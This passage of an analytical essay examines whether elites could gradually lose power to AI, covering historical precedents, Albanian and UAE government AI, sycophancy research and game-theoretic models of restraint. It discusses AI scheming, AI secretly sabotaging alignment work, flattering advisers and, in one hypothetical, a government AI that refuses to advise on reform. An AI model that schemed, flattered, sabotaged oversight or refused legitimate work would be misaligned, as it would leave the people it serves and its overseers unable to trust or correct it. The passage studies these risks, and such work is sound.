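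The history of taxation weakens the comparison further. English kings had to bargain with Parliament largely because they needed taxes, which it could refuse to grant. A ruler who lived on the revenue of automated firms would not have to bargain in this way. The British monarchy shows that a ruler can keep formal authority for centuries after losing real authority, but it lost that authority to people who could withhold something it needed.

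The same commenter thought that persuasion also played a part. The French court read Voltaire despite his hostility to it, because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. AI systems that wrote most of what rulers read might similarly persuade them to give up power. But wit would no longer be scarce, so the commenter guessed that even if people friendly to human rule paid for just 1 per cent of AI-written material, their share might be about as engaging as the rest.

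Some rulers did lose power to their own servants, which is closer to what Kulveit and Duvenaud have in mind. From the late seventh century, the Merovingian kings of the Franks increasingly left government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace. Einhard, a courtier of Charlemagne, later described a king who sat on his throne and gave foreign envoys the answers his officials had taught him. When a king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel ruled for four years without replacing him. In 751 Charles's son Pippin deposed the last Merovingian and became king.

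Einhard served the family that had taken the throne, so he had a reason to make the old kings look useless. The historian Ian Wood, in *The Merovingian Kingdoms* (1994), argues that the kings mattered for longer than Einhard suggests. In about 710, one king ruled against the mayor Grimoald in a dispute with the abbey of Saint-Denis. Still, over about two generations the kings lost most of their real authority, and the mayors fought mainly against rival nobles, not the kings. The Merovingians therefore partly answer the commenter's objection.

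The Abbasid caliph al-Mu'tasim, who ruled from 833 to 842, built his army around Turkish slave soldiers. They came from far away and had few local ties, so he could expect them to depend on him alone. A modern ruler might prefer machines for much the same reason. In 861 a group of Turkish officers murdered al-Mu'tasim's son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Four more caliphs followed in the next nine years, and at least three died violently. Hugh Kennedy's *The Armies of the Caliphs* (2001) stresses the importance of pay, which the soldiers lived on and the treasury often could not provide. Later caliphs recovered much of their control for several decades, before military commanders reduced the caliphs to figureheads in the tenth century.

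These servants had aims of their own. The mayors had land, armed followers and sons to promote, and the soldiers wanted their wages. An AI system that does what its ruler wants has no such competing aims, so neither case is good evidence about a ruler whose AI is loyal. They are better evidence of what might happen if the systems were misaligned, or if the companies behind them had ambitions. A ruler could then be worse off than the caliphs, who could play rival officers against each other and eventually rebuilt their authority. If one AI system ran the whole army, the ruler might have no rival officers to turn to.

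### What governments have handed over

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Diella would oversee all public procurement and deliver tenders "100 percent free from corruption". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. According to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025), a presidential decree authorised Rama to create the virtual ministry.

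A year later, there was little sign that Diella had decided any tenders. The head of the public procurement agency said the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Diella had no building, staff or budget of its own. The government had never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had asked the Constitutional Court to settle the question.

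Rama has also changed his description of the plan. When he announced a second system, Gjoni, he said that anyone with concerns could check the procurement process by hand. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning". The official account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that technology will support every step while people continue to make the decisions, and that Diella is still preparing to offer solutions for the process. The economy minister's target date for bringing AI into procurement was at least a year after Diella's appointment, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

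Diella therefore reverses the arrangement Kulveit has in mind, because the AI holds the title as a figurehead and people make the decisions. An AI that cannot take bribes offers little protection against corruption if the people who configure it can. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's own development.

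The United Arab Emirates has a larger plan and more means to carry it out. In April 2026 its government said that within two years it would convert half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which carries out series of actions on its own. *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers and heads of agencies partly on how fast they adopt it. This puts them under pressure from the ruler to delegate, even though no rival state is overtaking theirs, and a minister who insists on careful human review may damage her own career.

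The first steps were modest. Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) reported in May that the Cabinet had approved AI training for 80,000 federal employees, and that services for citizens, residents and businesses would change first. By the end of the first phase, the government had trained staff, assessed its services and chosen priorities, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*. Some projects would enter use in the next phase. In November the government unveiled FedAI, a shared platform that federal bodies are to use to build and run their own agents, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026).

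Advice to the Cabinet has changed more quickly. On 2 September 2026 the government launched a system of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, compare each new topic with past Cabinet decisions and give ministers a final recommendation on every subject. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reports that the system will also monitor decisions and how ministries carry them out. Ministers keep the formal authority to decide, but a system that advises on every item and checks it against past decisions could gain much of the real authority, especially over subjects a minister has no time to study.

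The prime minister may gain from the same system. If it follows up on his ministers' work day and night, he will know more about what they are doing. In the near term, this looks more like a ruler tightening control over his staff than losing it.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved issuing decisions with the support of agentic AI, "within a governed framework", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). The stated purposes are continuity and speed. How much power this transfers depends on which decisions it covers and whether a person must approve each one. For example, a system that decides which companies may operate has much more power than one that renews routine permits.

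The UAE also wants AI to help write its laws. In April 2025 the Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run a system that would speed up lawmaking, from research and drafting to enactment, by up to 70 per cent, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a government white paper on the plan proposes that AI draft new laws for review, within limits that people set, and then track the laws' effects. The official position, in the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi*, is that people must continue to lead the process.

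The speed target could make that difficult. As with the furniture company's purchasing, the faster AI does everything else, the more tempting it becomes to cut the human review.

Governments publish much less about military decisions. In the best-known account, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that officers had often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the report is right, the officers could reject a target but had almost no time to decide whether they should. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every strike.

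### The vetoes that remain

Some vetoes take effect if the ruler does nothing, while others lapse. In the United States, a bill becomes law if the president does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. If AI helped Congress pass many more and longer bills, she would have to rely on her own AI systems to find the ones worth vetoing. In Britain, a bill cannot become law without royal assent, so in principle the king could block any law by doing nothing. But no monarch has refused assent since Queen Anne in 1708, and a king who refused it against the wishes of an elected government would lose far more than he could gain.

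Courts have a different weakness, because they rely on other people to carry out their rulings. If a judge orders a prisoner's release today, a human jailer opens the door. In an automated prison, the door opens only if the prison's software accepts the order, so whoever decides which orders it accepts has power over the judge. Automation could also make courts stronger. If 10,000 clerks have to apply a ruling against an unlawful benefits rule, it might take years to reach every office, but a properly designed AI system could apply it everywhere on the same day.

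Judges would also need to understand what the government had done. Hadshar points out that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and asks how the US Supreme Court will analyse information in ten or twenty years. If judges depend on AI to explain the government's AI, they will need a system that the government doesn't control.

Rulers' clearest promise to keep a decision for people concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Their statement has no legal force and created no inspections, and Biden left office two months later, so whether the commitment holds now depends on what each government chooses to do.

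The promise covers only the decision itself, so AI could still be used in the steps before it, such as detecting missiles, estimating where they will land and proposing a response. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. But that policy was the administration's alone, and a later administration can replace it.

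The information matters because a president might have only about ten minutes to respond to an apparent attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. A president who got her warning, analysis and list of options from the same AI system would find it much harder to recognize a false alarm, even if only she could give the order.

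## Whether loyal AI advisers would prevent the loss

A president who got her warnings and options from a single AI system would have less to fear if the system were honest and shared her goals. It could tell her that an alarm looked false, that her ministers no longer understood their own departments, or that a law on her desk would be impossible to reverse. Many critics of the gradual-disempowerment argument think that elites with such advisers would keep their power.

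### The objection

Davidson sets out the case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects a few dozen people to run the leading states and AI companies. If researchers have solved alignment, those people can have truthful, superintelligent assistants, and he presumes they will want them. The assistants would tell them that they were about to lose control, and they would have selfish reasons to change course. They would also have time, because a gradual process lets people see what is going wrong before it is too late. So he thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that everyone would lose power unless AI is misaligned. (Leaders might also believe the warning and fail to agree on what to do, which is a separate problem.)

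Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection online, though he said he had not read the paper in detail. He assumed that developers could make AI do what they intended at little extra cost. Every owner could then afford an AI representative to look after her interests. She could at least ask it what would happen if her company adopted a particular structure, and reject any that would leave her powerless. Greenblatt finds it hard to imagine that nobody would ask such questions if alignment were solved. He accepts that many people might be deluded, but expects at least some to keep their power.

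Another forum critic expected elites to stay in control if developers can easily stop their AI from lying seriously, AI systems get no strong property rights before people are confident in their alignment, and there is no all-out global war. The critic agreed that any of these conditions would be hard to restore once it failed. The critic also guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance of AI scheming against people, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of serious lying even without scheming. Together, these guesses imply a nearly 30 per cent chance that the first condition fails.

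Davidson guesses that this outcome, if researchers solve alignment, is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment, but he doesn't base the ratio on a model. By his ratio, someone who gave such a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance would give this outcome 1 per cent. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected to the comparison, saying that a danger can deserve attention without being as likely as the biggest ones. Davidson agreed and qualified his summary.

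Even if loyal AI advisers kept owners and rulers in power, that would be little reassurance to ordinary citizens. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if very powerful AI pursues human goals, the few people who control it could have far more power than any existing technology provides.

### What "aligned" has to mean

Kulveit replied to Davidson that the dispute depends on what people mean by "aligned". In one common sense, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything terrible. Kulveit thinks elites could still lose power to such AI. He accepted Davidson's conclusion only for a much stronger sense, in which AI carries out what humanity would want after long reflection. Davidson answered that if AI resolved conflicts between its developer's wishes about as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much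 less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

A defender of the argument gave an example of how people could lose control even with an obedient, truthful AI. A company's AI says that it can build a successor that would beat the competition, but that the successor has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. It asks whether to go ahead, and the company says yes. If the company accepts the same odds every time it replaces its system, the chance that all the successors are aligned falls below half at the seventh successor. Davidson could fairly call this a loss through misalignment, but it would happen even though the company started with an aligned system that told it the truth.

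Companies are more likely to take such gambles if safer systems are slower or more expensive. The same defender imagined two rival teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, while team B adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would win but its people would lose control of it.

Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, B's AI can compete just as hard and still let its people decide how to use what it gains. If alignment isn't solved, B has to stop and work on it. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. B then wins half the time. If it spends a month on alignment, it wins only a third of the time. If that month's work has an even chance of succeeding, B wins and keeps control in one case out of six. That is a third of its original chance,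 but the reduction happens only once.

Greenblatt thought the disagreement came down to whether a team loses resources to alignment once or continually. A team that loses a tenth of its resources every year, relative to its rivals, has 35 per cent left after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty, whereas a single such loss leaves it with 90 per cent. The defender expected the losses to continue, partly because even a perfectly aligned system is risky to trust until someone has checked it thoroughly, and less careful rivals will skip the checks. Nobody yet knows how large these losses will be for systems that can run a company or a ministry.

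### Which wish to obey

Even an AI system that takes no extra resources to align has to decide what the person it serves wants, and people want conflicting things. A president may want his country to be rich in twenty years but also not want to hear tonight that his favourite policy is failing, so an assistant that keeps quiet about the failure is still obeying him.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, calls this problem the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". He argues that an AI system that satisfies people's wishes doesn't give them wisdom they lack. His example is Hugo Chávez, who as president of Venezuela could have consulted any of the world's best economists. Byrnes believes they would all have told him that price controls would harm the country, but Chávez either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes sees no reason to expect that having AI advisers to choose from would have made a difference.

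Developers could train AI to put a person's considered, long-term wishes first. But Byrnes argued that the system would then be steering its user towards choices the developer considers wiser, so the user would no longer be fully in control. A ruler therefore has to choose between an adviser that may let him ruin himself and one that takes some decisions away from him.

One answer is that foolish elites will lose power to those who take good advice. If only the owners of 1 per cent of the world's wealth took good advice and all the others lost everything, people would keep a hundredth of the influence they could have had. That loss would be enormous, but it would happen only once, and the owners who kept their influence would still be human. Byrnes's argument therefore gives more reason to expect today's elites to lose power than to expect all elites to lose it, unless a few careful people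 can't stop the danger by themselves.

Good advice can also be useless if the adviser is not allowed to help carry it out. One of the paper's authors imagined a government AI that tells its user the country is heading for disempowerment and needs massive reform. The AI then says it cannot advise on destabilising the government, because that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead.

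### Whether people would choose the truth

To argue against his own position, Davidson imagined a world where companies could build truthful AI but did not sell it. Customers would prefer systems that flattered them and their political side, and states would prefer ones that justified their military plans. Companies might even stop admitting to themselves that their products were untruthful, which would leave their own owners and staff with no honest system to consult.

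There is good evidence that people like flattery from AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

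In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those given a flattering model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those given a non-flattering one, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises, people considered themselves more intelligent and empathetic after talking to agreeable models. A head of government whose AI advisers had this effect would have little reason to replace them.

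Records of ordinary use offer similar evidence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the researchers also worked on the original gradual-disempowerment paper. Severe signs of the most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe signs more favourably than average. Such signs also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The researchers measured the potential for harm, and in most cases could not see what users did afterwards.

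A later study suggests that it may be easy to get a truthful adviser, but that people may find it hard to like. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then pressed it to accept wrong answers.

| Instructions to the model | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
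| Agree with the user and offer strong support | 8.7% |

About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the versions, including a more mildly flattering one. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary model, so a company might gain little by adding more flattery. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used.

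A few lines of instructions made the model much more accurate under pressure, which supports Davidson's view that elites could have truthful AI if they wanted it. They would also have more reason to want it than the people in these experiments, who had little to lose from a flattering but wrong answer. A chief executive who loses a billion dollars through bad advice will probably look for a better adviser. Davidson adds that AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this honesty may well carry over to matters they can't check. However, flattery does the most damage when nobody can check the advice for years, and powerful people have often preferred agreeable advisers even when the stakes were high.

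### Honest advice that is wrong

Loyal advisers can also make honest mistakes. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast short-term share returns, a task that gave them no reason to deceive anyone. Individual shares tend to reverse direction, but the models predicted that trends would continue. Their forecasts were too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow.

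Executives may accept errors like these. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some then discussed it with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and all of them forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and improved. The experiment covered only one share over one period, so the cautious forecasts may have been more accurate by luck. But it is among the few experiments on people who run organisations, and it found that an AI adviser made their judgement worse without being disloyal.

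People move only part of the way towards what AI recommends, at least when they have already made up their own minds. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. Two OpenAI models had produced a risky and a cautious portfolio from the same information in 2024. Each employee then saw one of these portfolios and could revise their choice. About 81 per cent did so, nearly all towards the advice. On average, the two groups' final portfolios differed by 37 per cent of the gap between the two recommendations. The advice people saw affected how much risk they took, but had no detectable effect on the return they could expect for that risk.

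The employees therefore kept most of the control over their portfolios, but the choice of AI model had a large effect on people who did not know which model they were using. The employees had also chosen a portfolio before they saw the advice. A minister whose AI system gives her a recommendation before she has studied the subject may have no view of her own to weigh against it.

### Changing what elites want

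AI could also influence elites through what they read and watch, long before they ask for advice. Davidson accepts that AI may produce most culture, but he expects people to keep choosing what to consume, because they will have the money. He argues that people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. He does not consider this argument decisive.

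Kulveit replied that the argument treats people's tastes as given, although culture largely creates them. His example was Elon Musk, whom he called the world's richest person. He wrote that people in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts that influence right-wing discussion on US Twitter, and live mainly on what they earn from their posts. Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are, but Kulveit believes they can still influence what Musk thinks. He also thinks Musk often holds ideas that are bad for Musk himself.

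Davidson answered that such ideas had probably reduced Musk's power, but that Musk was still exceptionally productive. An idea that left people constantly addicted to their phones would not spread among successful people, because it would stop them succeeding. Davidson also pointed out that people would own the AI systems that produced culture. Another participant asked why, in that case, people already run clickbait businesses. The owners of such a business want money and attention, and need not care how its articles affect readers, some of whom may be owners too.

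Kulveit offered no evidence of how much these accounts had changed Musk's mind. If he is right, the example shows that great wealth does not protect a person from influence that takes few resources. But Musk still controls his companies. For elites to lose power this way, the ideas they adopt would have to lead them to give it up.

One idea that could do this is successionism, the belief that AI should take over from humans. An owner who believed this might leave her fortune to an AI system, and a truthful adviser would have nothing to warn her about, since she would already know what she was giving up. Davidson can imagine such beliefs spreading because they are convenient. People who grow rich by handing decisions to AI would like to think they are doing the right thing.

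He doubts that culture would change this much. He argues that large changes often happen because an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer by then. One reply was that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, because they stop working and lose touch. This is less true of owners. A 90-year-old billionaire can still vote her shares, so the views of today's elites might last a long time.

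### AI that is only partly aligned

Davidson finds the argument most distinctive for AI that is neither fully loyal nor rebellious. Such AI reliably does tasks that people can check and does not seek power, but it fails to serve its principal's deeper aims.

Suppose the owner of the furniture company wants to make tables that people will hand down to their grandchildren. Her AI system is trained on results she can measure within a year, such as costs, sales and returns. Its figures are always accurate, and it obeys every instruction. Each season it recommends a slightly cheaper glue or a thinner board, and the figures improve. After fifteen years, she owns a very profitable company that makes furniture she would be ashamed to give her family. If she asks whether anything is wrong, the system accurately reports that returns are at a record low.

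She could still stop this if she noticed it, because the system would not resist. In Davidson's extreme version, owners have to keep using superintelligent systems to stay competitive, even though the systems give them only a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99 per cent of the resources to the systems' own goals. This resembles the diverted capacity in Pinter's model.

Davidson thinks this middle state may be unstable. People would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, and he expects these systems to think more than a hundred times as fast as humans. If they were aligned enough to make some progress, they could build better-aligned systems, which would then make further progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work instead, they would be the power-seeking AI that most safety researchers already worry about. Some systems might neither help much nor sabotage the work, but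 Davidson thinks people would probably notice and try to fix them.

He also gives reasons why the middle state might last. It may be very hard to work out what a person would want on reflection, especially once the economy is too complicated for anyone to follow. Alignment may get harder as AI becomes more capable, so that research never catches up. Aligned systems may always cost more to run. A society that had grown comfortable with its AI might spend a shrinking share of its resources on alignment, or choose not to use a solution it already had.

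Much depends on whether AI systems can measure their own progress. The Claude agents that closed 97 per cent of a performance gap in Anthropic's alignment experiment worked to a scoring rule that people had written. Nobody has a comparable score for whether an adviser serves the deeper aims of the person it advises. Davidson's feedback loop might therefore quickly fix the faults that people can measure and leave the rest, which define the middle state.

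### Whether handing over is a loss

Davidson questions whether people should mind giving up decisions at all. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI. He compares human decision-makers in a world with well-aligned AI to a ten-year-old making big decisions. Greenblatt also does not object to AI making the decisions, but cares about who gets to spend the profits.

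*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers some support for this view. It argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Sharma and colleagues also say that deferring to AI does not in itself disempower anyone, and that losing a skill doesn't either if people can still understand their situation and act on their values. Their example is someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars.

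But people can get the outcome they want without being able to change it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people could stay numerous and prosperous and still permanently lose their influence over where civilisation is going. On this account, their influence depends on whether they can in practice challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A furniture company's owner who loves every table it makes has still lost control over the tables if she could not change them.

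She has a practical reason to care about this even if she is happy today. Suppose an AI system's decisions are worth 100 a year to her, while her own would be worth 80. Each year there is a small chance that the system goes wrong, after which its decisions are worth only 20. If she can take control back, she has one bad year and then gets 80 a year from her own decisions.

| Yearly chance that the system goes wrong | Average over 30 years if she can take control back | Average if she cannot |
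|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 89 |
| 3% | 92 | 72 |

At 1 per cent, handing over her decisions is better than making them herself, even if she can never undo it, as Davidson argues. At 3 per cent, a permanent handover leaves her worse off than keeping the decisions, but a reversible one is still clearly better. A permanent handover therefore makes sense only if she is very sure of the system, and any doubt makes the right to take control back more valuable.

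An owner's or ruler's wishes may also change. A system that pursues what she wanted at 40 could become a burden when she is 60, unless it accepts new instructions. Parents who make decisions for a ten-year-old expect to stop when the child grows up, but if AI remains more capable than people, handing decisions to it has no natural end. Elites who want to take their decisions back one day will have to arrange for that before they hand them over.

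## Whether the people at the top could agree to stop

An owner or ruler who takes decisions back from AI may fall behind rivals who don't. A furniture company that returns to human review may lose its customers if its rivals do not do the same. A government that slows down its military AI may fear losing a war. So even leaders who believed every warning from a truthful adviser might need their rivals to stop at the same time.

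### Why agreement might be easy

Davidson thinks the people at the top could agree to stop. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he finds it hard to picture how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power. The United States and China lead the field, few companies build the most capable systems, and governments can regulate those companies. A deal between the two governments might therefore cover most frontier AI development. Both would expect to deal with each other for years, so each could retaliate if the other broke its word. Everyone involved would also want to keep their power.

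Davidson also expects truthful AI to help leaders coordinate. For example, two governments could each tell an AI mediator the least they would accept. The mediator could reveal only whether a deal was possible, so neither government would have to disclose its position first.

Davidson suggests that if talks failed, leaders could wait out the competition in a bunker, or as scanned copies of their brains, and later control whatever their AI delegates had won. But this would work only if the delegates still obeyed them at the end.

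A recent experiment gives some reason for caution about using AI systems as go-betweens. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) ran simulations in which 30 AI agents could stay independent or share costs in a group under a leader, who could exploit the members. Groups repeatedly formed, grew, lost their members after leaders exploited them, and formed again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and its smaller GPT-6 Luna were about equally willing to lead, but Sol began exploiting members more often in the same situations. The leaders were meant to be self-interested, so the result doesn't show that a mediator instructed to be fair would cheat, but it does suggest that a more capable model is not automatically more trustworthy.

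### Restraint as a repeated game

Economists study promises like these with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two governments can each hold back on AI or race ahead. If both hold back, each gets 3 points a year. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single year, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped.

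Repetition can change this. Suppose each side holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year. A government that keeps its promise gets 3 every year. One that cheats gets 5 once and 1 every year after that. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

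which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A government that values next year at least half as much as this year has no reason to cheat.

Few governments are less patient than that, but δ also depends on how likely the leader is to stay in office. A president who has a one-in-four chance of losing office each year, and cares about nothing that happens afterward, has a δ of at most 0.75.

Secrecy makes the condition harder to meet. If the cheating goes undetected for *k* years, the cheater gets 5 in each of those years before the retaliation starts, and the condition becomes δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 0.5. If detection takes four years, δ must be at least 0.84. The president with a δ of 0.75 would keep a promise if her rival could detect cheating within two years, but not if it took three.

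Retaliation may also fail, because a government that races in secret might build AI so far ahead of its rival's that the rival can no longer do anything about it. Suppose this happens with probability *p*, and the cheater then gets 5 every year forever. Restraint now requires (1 − *p*)δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 0.5.

| Chance that cheating wins an unbeatable lead | δ needed if detection takes 1 year | δ needed if detection takes 4 years |
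|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 50% or more | Impossible | Impossible |

If cheating has at least an even chance of winning permanently, no amount of patience is enough to keep rivals to an agreement. Much of Davidson's case therefore depends on how far ahead a secret project could get before anyone noticed. A slow transition supports his case, because a country that gains a few per cent a year from delegating to AI will not leave its rival helpless by the time the rival finds out. But if AI systems can rapidly build better AI systems, even a short period of cheating could be decisive.

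Under permanent retaliation, one false alarm ends the agreement. If monitors wrongly report cheating in 5 per cent of years, the agreement has only a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Governments could instead punish each violation for a limited time. If they detect cheating immediately and respond with two years of racing, restraint holds when δ is at least 0.62. Limited punishment therefore weakens deterrence only a little, as long as cheating is detected quickly and gives no lasting lead.

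Even patient governments with good monitoring may still end up racing, because if each expects the other to race, neither can improve its position by stopping alone. The game shows that an agreement could last, but not how two suspicious governments would reach one.

### What they would have to check

Davidson lists many obstacles when he tries to make the strongest case against his own view. One is a circular problem with inspection. To confirm that another country's AI will keep a promise, one country's AI would have to examine all of the other's training data and code for anything hidden. The second country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass its secrets to the first. It could be reassured only by a similar inspection of the first country's AI.

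An agreement to limit the training of new models might work, because governments could base it on things that are easier to see, such as the number of advanced chips in a data centre or how much electricity it uses. A promise to keep people in charge of decisions is much harder to check, because an inspector can see that a general signed an order but not whether he understood it. Two armies could comply on paper while their officers approved whatever the AI proposed.

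Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' mathematical model shows how delay and weak detection work together. In it, members commit to a leader for *L* rounds at a time. A leader who exploits one of them gains *d* in each of those rounds. With probability α, that member then finds out and leaves, which costs the leader *D* in every later round. The leader has no reason to exploit anyone if

αδ<sup>*L*</sup>*D* ≥ *d*(1 − δ<sup>*L*</sup>)

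If δ is 0.9 and detection is certain, the threat of leaving deters any gain up to 9 times *D* when members can leave after one round, but only up to 1.9 times *D* when they have to wait four. If members have only a 50% chance of finding out and leaving, both limits fall by half. The model concerns groups and their leaders, not rival states, but finding out sooner and being free to respond would help in both cases.

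### Dividing the gains

Someone who co-wrote the gradual-disempowerment paper told Davidson that elites might also fail to agree because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation.

In the example, joint restraint is worth 6 points a year to the two countries between them, and joint racing only 2. Each would prefer an equal split to a race, but each would also prefer a split of 4 and 2, even if it got the 2. A country with a lead might demand 4 because it expects to win the race. The other country would then get only 2 points from restraint and be more tempted to cheat. It would need a δ of at least 0.75 to keep its promise, while the leader would need only 0.25. A deal that reflects today's balance of power may therefore fail because the weaker side has too little reason to keep it.

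Freezing AI at its current level would require the country that is behind to accept second place indefinitely.

### Who counts as "the people at the top"

A few dozen leaders could perhaps agree to stop, but Davidson, raising an objection to his own argument, counts hundreds of senior staff at AI laboratories, government officials and company owners. He adds that democratic checks and balances make it harder for officials to coordinate. If each party to an agreement has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it in a given year, the chance that all of them keep it is 90 per cent with two parties and 36 per cent with twenty.

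Some leaders may think the others have terrible beliefs or have done terrible things, and so refuse a deal that would benefit them. Davidson gives the conflicts between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine as examples. He also sees a difficulty with the strongest kind of commitment, handing full military power to a jointly trusted AI system. Leaders would reasonably be wary of this, because they would be giving up the control they wanted the deal to protect.

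Competition law is also an obstacle for companies, because it often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown can look like such an agreement. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

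Governments can solve this problem for companies under their own laws. In the example, fining any company that races more than 2 points makes holding back the better choice whatever its rivals do, even if it cares only about this year. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 8 points. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so they would have to rely on retaliation.

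### Power now, loss later

Some leaders may not want an agreement. Davidson suggests that each group might happily raise its relative status by 5 per cent for the next 20 years, even if doing so added 1 per cent to the risk of catastrophe after that.

A leader who gives each year 5 per cent less weight than the one before puts 64 per cent of the total weight on the next 20 years. If 5 per cent more status makes those years 5 per cent better for him, he gains 3.2 per cent of the total and risks losing about 0.4 per cent. He would turn the trade down only if he discounted the future by less than about 1 per cent a year.

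If twenty groups all accept, their gains in status cancel out but the risks add up to about 18 per cent, so all of them are worse off even though each made a sensible choice.

Davidson doubts that most people would accept, because they will expect to live very long lives and will have more to lose once life is very good. Arguing against his own view, however, he suggests that the selfish reasons to stop might be weak. In the scenario he imagines, which he considers unlikely, elites survive but lose their say over what happens to most of the world's resources in the distant future. That loss is easier to ignore than a threat to next year's profits.

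### The companies' promises in 2026

The year 2026 is a first test of whether leaders will restrain themselves. Their promises differ in whether they are binding, whether outsiders can check them, and what leaders would give up by keeping them.

| Promise | Binding? | Can others check it? | Cost to those who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
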